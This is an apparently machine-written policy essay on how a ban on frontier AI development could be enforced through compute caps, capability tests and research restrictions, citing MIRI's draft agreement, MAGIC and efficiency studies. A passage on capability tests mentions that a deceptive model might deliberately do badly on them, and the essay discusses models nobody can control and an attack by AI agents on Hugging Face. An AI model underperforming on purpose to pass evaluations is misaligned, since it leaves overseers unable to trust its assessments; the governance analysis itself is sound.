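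Open-weight models can help with the defense too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, even though the attacking models were more capable. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is exaggerated, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Hugging Face has skilled engineers and could respond within days, so its experience supports Delangue's argument mainly for similar organizations.

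In biology, M is much longer. A frontier model might suggest a vaccine as soon as another model can help design the virus, but people still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions of people. Supporters of adaptation buffers would stockpile protective equipment in advance, but a better model does little to speed up stockpiling. If a model behind the frontier can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, a lag of four or ten months only postpones the danger.

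A model's position relative to the frontier matters for attacks on systems whose owners can repair them faster than capability spreads, such as browsers, cloud services and the networks of well-run companies. A team attacking these systems with a model six months old has a real disadvantage, which grows with the lag. Only the model's absolute capability matters for biological weapons and for attacks on organizations that repair their systems slowly or never. The same applies to a model that its developers can't control, since the existence of a more capable model wouldn't make it controllable.

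## Which line a ban on frontier AI development should enforce

People who want to ban frontier AI development mostly fear models that nobody can control, or that could help somebody kill a great many people. Each danger begins at a fixed level of capability. A ban has to keep everyone below those levels for as long as it lasts, including small teams, whose costs fall every year. How hard that is depends partly on whether the ban exempts anyone.

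### A complete halt or a monopoly

Under a complete halt, such as the one in MIRI's draft agreement, nobody may train a model beyond the line. The lawful frontier then stops moving, and matching it takes less and less compute. Suppose the best model at the start of the halt took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If the compute needed to reach its level falls threefold a year, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP can match it after about 5.7 years, and later runs can pass it. Nobody is building stronger models in the meantime, so defenders have no growing lead to rely on.

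Under a monopoly, one authorized project may go beyond the line while everyone else must stay below it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an international project that would develop advanced AI in a single, highly secure facility, and member countries would prohibit all other training runs above 10^24 FLOP. According to *Taking control* (2023), a global cap on everyone else would let such a project study how to control powerful AI without having to race anybody.

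A monopoly could preserve a lead that defenders can use, but a cautious project might not have much of a lead. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to start with models about as capable as existing ones, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and make them provably safe. MAGIC would build more capable models only if it succeeded, and would otherwise stop until there was a breakthrough. Such a project could spend years without getting ahead of the models outsiders already have. A project that moved fast enough to keep a large lead would take many of the risks the ban is meant to prevent.

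MAGIC's discoveries could also leak. For safety reasons, it might look for ways to get the same capability from a smaller model whose workings nobody fully understands. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that outsiders could apply the same methods to the largest existing models and make them much more capable, so they would vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. It stayed hidden from the public, but Soviet spies inside it passed details of the bomb's design to Moscow.

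If a method that cut training compute tenfold leaked, every outsider would immediately need only a tenth as much compute to reach the dangerous level. A leaked model would be worse, because a limit on training doesn't stop anyone from running a model that already exists.

One regime could also lead to the other. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending the halt they propose. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes letting an international agency lift the cap once the agency has compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

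### Stopping all advances or only dangerous ones

MIRI points out that a halt can have two aims. One is to stop anyone from ever training a model more capable than those that existed before the agreement. Someone worried about job losses might want this, since even a slightly better model could have a large effect on employment. The other is to stop only superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous models, while letting people have the best models that don't add much to the risk of catastrophe.

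If the aim is to stop all advances, regulators know what capability level to enforce, because they can compare a new model with existing ones. But if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a legal training run under MIRI's main limit of 10^24 FLOP could match DeepSeek's R1, a near-frontier model of 2025, after about fifteen months. The limit would therefore have to start well below 10^24 FLOP or begin falling almost immediately.

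If the aim is to stop only dangerous models, the margin may be much larger, but nobody knows how large. MIRI has this aim, but because of that uncertainty it still starts below the existing frontier. Both aims therefore lead to similar limits at first. If regulators later learned that somewhat better models were safe, MIRI could raise its limit, but somebody who wanted to protect jobs would have no reason to agree.

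### Four possible lines

Whatever the aim, inspectors need a rule that they can apply to a particular training run.

| Line | What it forbids | Can inspectors check it before training ends? | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-connected threshold | Runs within some factor of the largest to date | Yes, if they know the size of both runs | Stays still under a halt; can rise with the sanctioned project under a monopoly |
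| Fixed amount of compute | Runs above a set number of operations | Yes | Allows more capable models every year |
| Capability test | Models that can do a specified dangerous thing | Only partly, by testing unfinished models | Keeps its meaning but has to cover ever cheaper runs |
| Falling compute cap | Runs above a number that regulators keep lowering | Yes | Holds capability roughly steady but forbids more and more ordinary work |

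Kumar and Manning studied frontier-connected thresholds as a way to decide who has to report to a regulator, but such a threshold works poorly for a ban. Under a complete halt, the largest run to date stops growing, so the threshold becomes a fixed amount of compute. Under a monopoly, the threshold rises whenever the sanctioned project does a larger run. If the project's largest run grows fourfold a year, outsiders are allowed to train with four times as much compute each year, and their methods also improve. Regulators could leave the project out of the calculation, but then the threshold is fixed again.

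A capability test comes closest to measuring what a ban is supposed to prevent. *Training Compute Thresholds* explains why such a test is hard to use. Testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, and small changes in how they phrase a question can change the result. A developer might deliberately make a model do badly on the test, or a deceptive model might do so by itself.

Timing is a bigger problem for a ban, because by the time a model fails a test, the dangerous model already exists. As a partial remedy, Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors could request copies of the unfinished model during training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and pause the training if the model showed worrying abilities. This would help if danger developed gradually, but not if a dangerous ability appeared between two tests or if inspectors didn't know about the run.

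Regulators might instead limit effective compute, which counts a run as larger if it uses better methods. Such a limit wouldn't need to fall as methods improved. But nobody can calculate a model's effective compute before training it and measuring its performance, and *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends against using it in regulation. MIRI's draft gets some of the same benefit by restricting monitored runs to a list of approved methods and having inspectors read the training code before the run begins. As long as the methods stay the same, a given amount of compute should keep producing about the same capability.

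The reason for a falling cap is that nobody can count on the methods staying the same everywhere. Miotti's treaty, an early version, starts the cap at 10^24 FLOP and has countries meet at least once a year to review it, on the explicit assumption that dangerous AI will need less compute over time. The meetings might be too infrequent, because if the compute needed fell tenfold a year, a cap that started with a hundredfold margin would have only a tenfold margin by the next review. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests examining a threshold at least every couple of months.

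It also treats the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall. If society gets better at handling a capability, regulators can lower the threshold more slowly, or even raise it. This reasoning is sensible for hacking, but society's adaptation makes little difference for a model that nobody can control.

A falling cap is the best of the four for a ban aimed at a fixed danger, because inspectors can apply it before a training run starts and it tracks the dangerous level of capability. Regulators would still need to test the capabilities of permitted models, because the cap would fall too slowly if they underestimated efficiency gains. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* makes the general point that compute and capability thresholds have distinct functions and can't replace each other.

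### How long a margin lasts

Suppose the dangerous level needs 10^26 FLOP when the ban starts and the cap is 10^24, so that legal runs are a hundredfold below it. If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year and the cap stays put, a legal run can reach the dangerous level after

log 100 / log r years.

If regulators lower the cap by the same factor r each year, the margin stays at a hundredfold.

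| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a fixed cap of 10^24 fails | Cap after five years if regulators keep the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2 | 10^19 FLOP |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 4 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 1.2-fold | about 25 | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |

At the threefold rate, the cap falls to 10^22 FLOP after 4.2 years, the level at which MIRI's draft only starts to require approval. That much training costs about $10,000 at MIRI's prices, and a single H100 running at full speed could do it in about four months. The cap would by then forbid even Puro-2B's best model, which its developers trained on gaming cards. After five years at the tenfold rate, one H100 could exceed the cap in under three hours.

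A lower cap helps only if inspectors can enforce it. At the threefold rate, sixteen unmonitored chips could reach the dangerous level after about five and a half years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the technology most needed to verify a treaty, such as chips that securely count their own operations, is the least mature. It cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. Even the shortest total is longer than the fixed cap would last at the threefold rate. Until the technology is widely deployed, inspectors would have to rely on visits, cameras, power measurements and the developers' own records.

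The margin also has to allow for unexpected advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold. An invention of that size would immediately cut a hundredfold margin to about fourteenfold. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests a roughly tenfold buffer for future improvements in what developers do with a model after its main training. If regulators reserved that much of the hundredfold margin, the remaining tenfold would last only 2.1 years at the threefold rate.

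Regulators would also have to estimate r during a halt, when fewer people are training and publishing models. Scher and colleagues expect monitored training runs to keep the authorities somewhat up to date. Under their agreement, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in a security emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

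All this becomes much easier at the 1.2-fold rate, because the original cap would last about 25 years, long enough for the kind of halt MIRI has in mind. The outcome therefore depends on how much a ban slows efficiency gains. To bring the rate down to 1.2-fold a year, a ban would have to eliminate about five-sixths of the progress, measured in logarithms, if the starting rate is threefold, and 92% if it is tenfold.

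### Whether a compute cap slows research

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap on compute might by itself slow efficiency gains. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much from 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware from the original publication.

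Many of these experiments were small. Those for the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, often because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model. But some of those nine needed a lot of hardware. The researchers who developed ZeRO, a method for training large models across many chips, used a cluster about as fast as fifty H100s.

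Barnett then counted how many innovations could have been developed under different compute caps. Capping total operations at GPT-2's training compute, or hardware at eight H100s, would still have allowed about half of them. MIRI would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The count could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out failed experiments, the later, larger runs that showed whether an innovation still worked at scale, and secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which often run the largest experiments. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully. They could stop unpromising experiments earlier, run the same hardware for longer or look for ideas that need less compute to test.

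If all the innovations were equally valuable and a cap prevented exactly half of them, progress would halve in logarithmic terms, so a threefold annual gain would become 1.7-fold. The hundredfold margin would then last 8.4 years instead of 4.2, which is a substantial delay but far short of 25 years.

A cap might have more effect on future research. Among innovations that took a measurable amount of training, the compute used in experiments has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, Barnett expects the median project to use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s in 2028. A limit at that level would then restrict about half of such projects. But this trend reflects how much compute researchers use when they have plenty of it, which may be much more than they need.

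Innovations also probably differ in value. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates improvements that depend on scale from those that help at any scale. It estimates from published results that the Transformer reduced the compute needed 20- to 50-fold and mixture-of-experts designs 7- to 11-fold. It classifies both as dependent on scale, although Gundlach and colleagues treat the saving from mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of two. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and rotary embeddings, which encode word order, help at any scale, but each reduces compute less than twofold.

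Sanderson and colleagues also trained small versions of GPT-2 with different techniques and measured how much sooner each version reached a given accuracy at predicting text. In the table, a figure below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

| Technique | Saving with 50 million parameters | Saving with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
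| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The techniques in the top three rows should help at any scale, and they do help at both scales tested. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware can slow progress but can't stop it. However, the combined saving fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so these gains may depend on scale more than the name implies. The last two techniques improved with size but at best broke even. Results from two small models, trained for about a twelfth of the usual number of steps, are weak evidence about a run of 10^24 FLOP. Still, researchers under a cap could plausibly keep finding small savings and miss many of the large ones.

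A complete halt would also remove some sources of efficiency gains that these studies don't measure. Nobody could train stronger teacher models for others to distill, or test a promising method in a very large run. Under a monopoly, the sanctioned project could still do both, and how quickly everyone else's efficiency improved would depend partly on what leaked.

### Banning the research itself

Because a compute cap probably isn't enough, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. Their proposed agreement covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. A technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Governments couldn't fund banned research, and nobody could lawfully publish or teach it. Work on specific applications, such as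 medical diagnosis or climate modeling, would remain legal. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some such restrictions to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

The harm to science could be large. Many methods in machine learning are general, so a better way to train a chatbot may also be a better way to train a program that recognizes tumors. Officials would have to decide case by case which side of the line a project was on, and a cautious university might avoid such research altogether. The 36 innovations in Barnett's catalog all came from published work, which academics and small companies could use as freely as Meta and DeepSeek did. Outsiders would also find it harder to check what the remaining legal models can do if they couldn't discuss how developers train them.

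Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that leaving it unrestricted would be worse, because governments would eventually have to monitor home computers if efficiency keeps improving. This argument is convincing only if the dangerous level can come within reach of a home computer and the ban lasts long enough for that to happen. For a pause of a year or two with a large margin, the restrictions would have large downsides and little benefit.

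Governments and scientists have restricted research before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about designing nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen comes up with it. The courts never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have tested it. American export rules treated cryptography as a weapon until 1996. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed among themselves not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Cryptography is probably the closest parallel to AI research, since both consist of mathematics and code. Strong encryption software spread around the world before the export rules changed.

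Enforcement would be easier if only a few people could do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Barnett warns that researchers might move to countries that don't cooperate, and that governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programs.

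Smaller projects are harder to detect. If half of the past innovations would have been possible with eight H100s, a few people with a modest cluster could continue such work in private. The leading AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, so far more than the 5,000 could attempt it. A legal ban would still discourage most of them. Scher and colleagues point out that most researchers want to obey the law and have a job, and a method that nobody can publish spreads slowly. Nobody has measured how much such a ban would reduce efficiency gains, so the 1.2-fold rate is a goal rather than a prediction.

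A monopoly has an advantage here because it could employ many of the researchers who would otherwise lose their jobs. An international center set up in 1994 similarly paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. MAGIC would also forbid its scientists to work on similar projects after they left.

### AI systems that do the research

Interviews and employment checks rely on people doing the research. Barnett writes that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI could automate their work. Sanderson and colleagues expect automated search to be especially good at finding improvements that already appear in small models, because each experiment takes little compute. A compute cap does little to prevent that kind of search. Mirendil's project had one researcher, which suggests that such work may already need very few people.

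When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. Inspectors therefore mainly had to tell whether somebody was training a model or only running one. They could do this partly by connecting chips with cables that are fast enough for running a model but too slow for training. Such cables don't stop people from using a model to design better training methods, because that only requires running it, so inspectors would need to know what people were using the model for.

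AI companies already scan their customers' requests for signs of weapons work. Research on training methods is harder to recognize because it looks much like ordinary programming. When a model runs on a private cluster, the owner may be the only one who sees the requests. If a model good enough for this research is already public, a ban on training can't withdraw it, but it can slow the model's users by limiting their experiments.

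### Open-weight models already released

MIRI would let people use open-weight models that predate the ban but limit further training to 10^23 FLOP. Miotti's treaty is stricter and would prohibit even possessing or using a model above its cap of 10^24 FLOP. Governments could stop companies from offering such models, but they couldn't find every copy on a private drive.

The limit on further training needs to fall over time for the same reason as the main cap. If methods for improving a finished model become three times as efficient each year, regulators would have to lower this limit to 10^21 FLOP after 4.2 years to keep the original margin. That is less than Vergnes used in the $998 evening project. The margin may also be smaller from the start, because most of the training has already been done when the model is released. If an open-weight model needed another 10^24 FLOP to become dangerous,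 a limit of 10^23 would be only tenfold below that. If regulators left it unchanged, it would fail in about two years at the threefold rate.

Each stronger open-weight model released before a ban can reduce this margin further. A government that might want a ban later therefore has a reason to restrict such releases before it is ready to restrict training. The restriction would also hurt defenders, since Hugging Face used an open-weight model when OpenAI's agents attacked the company.
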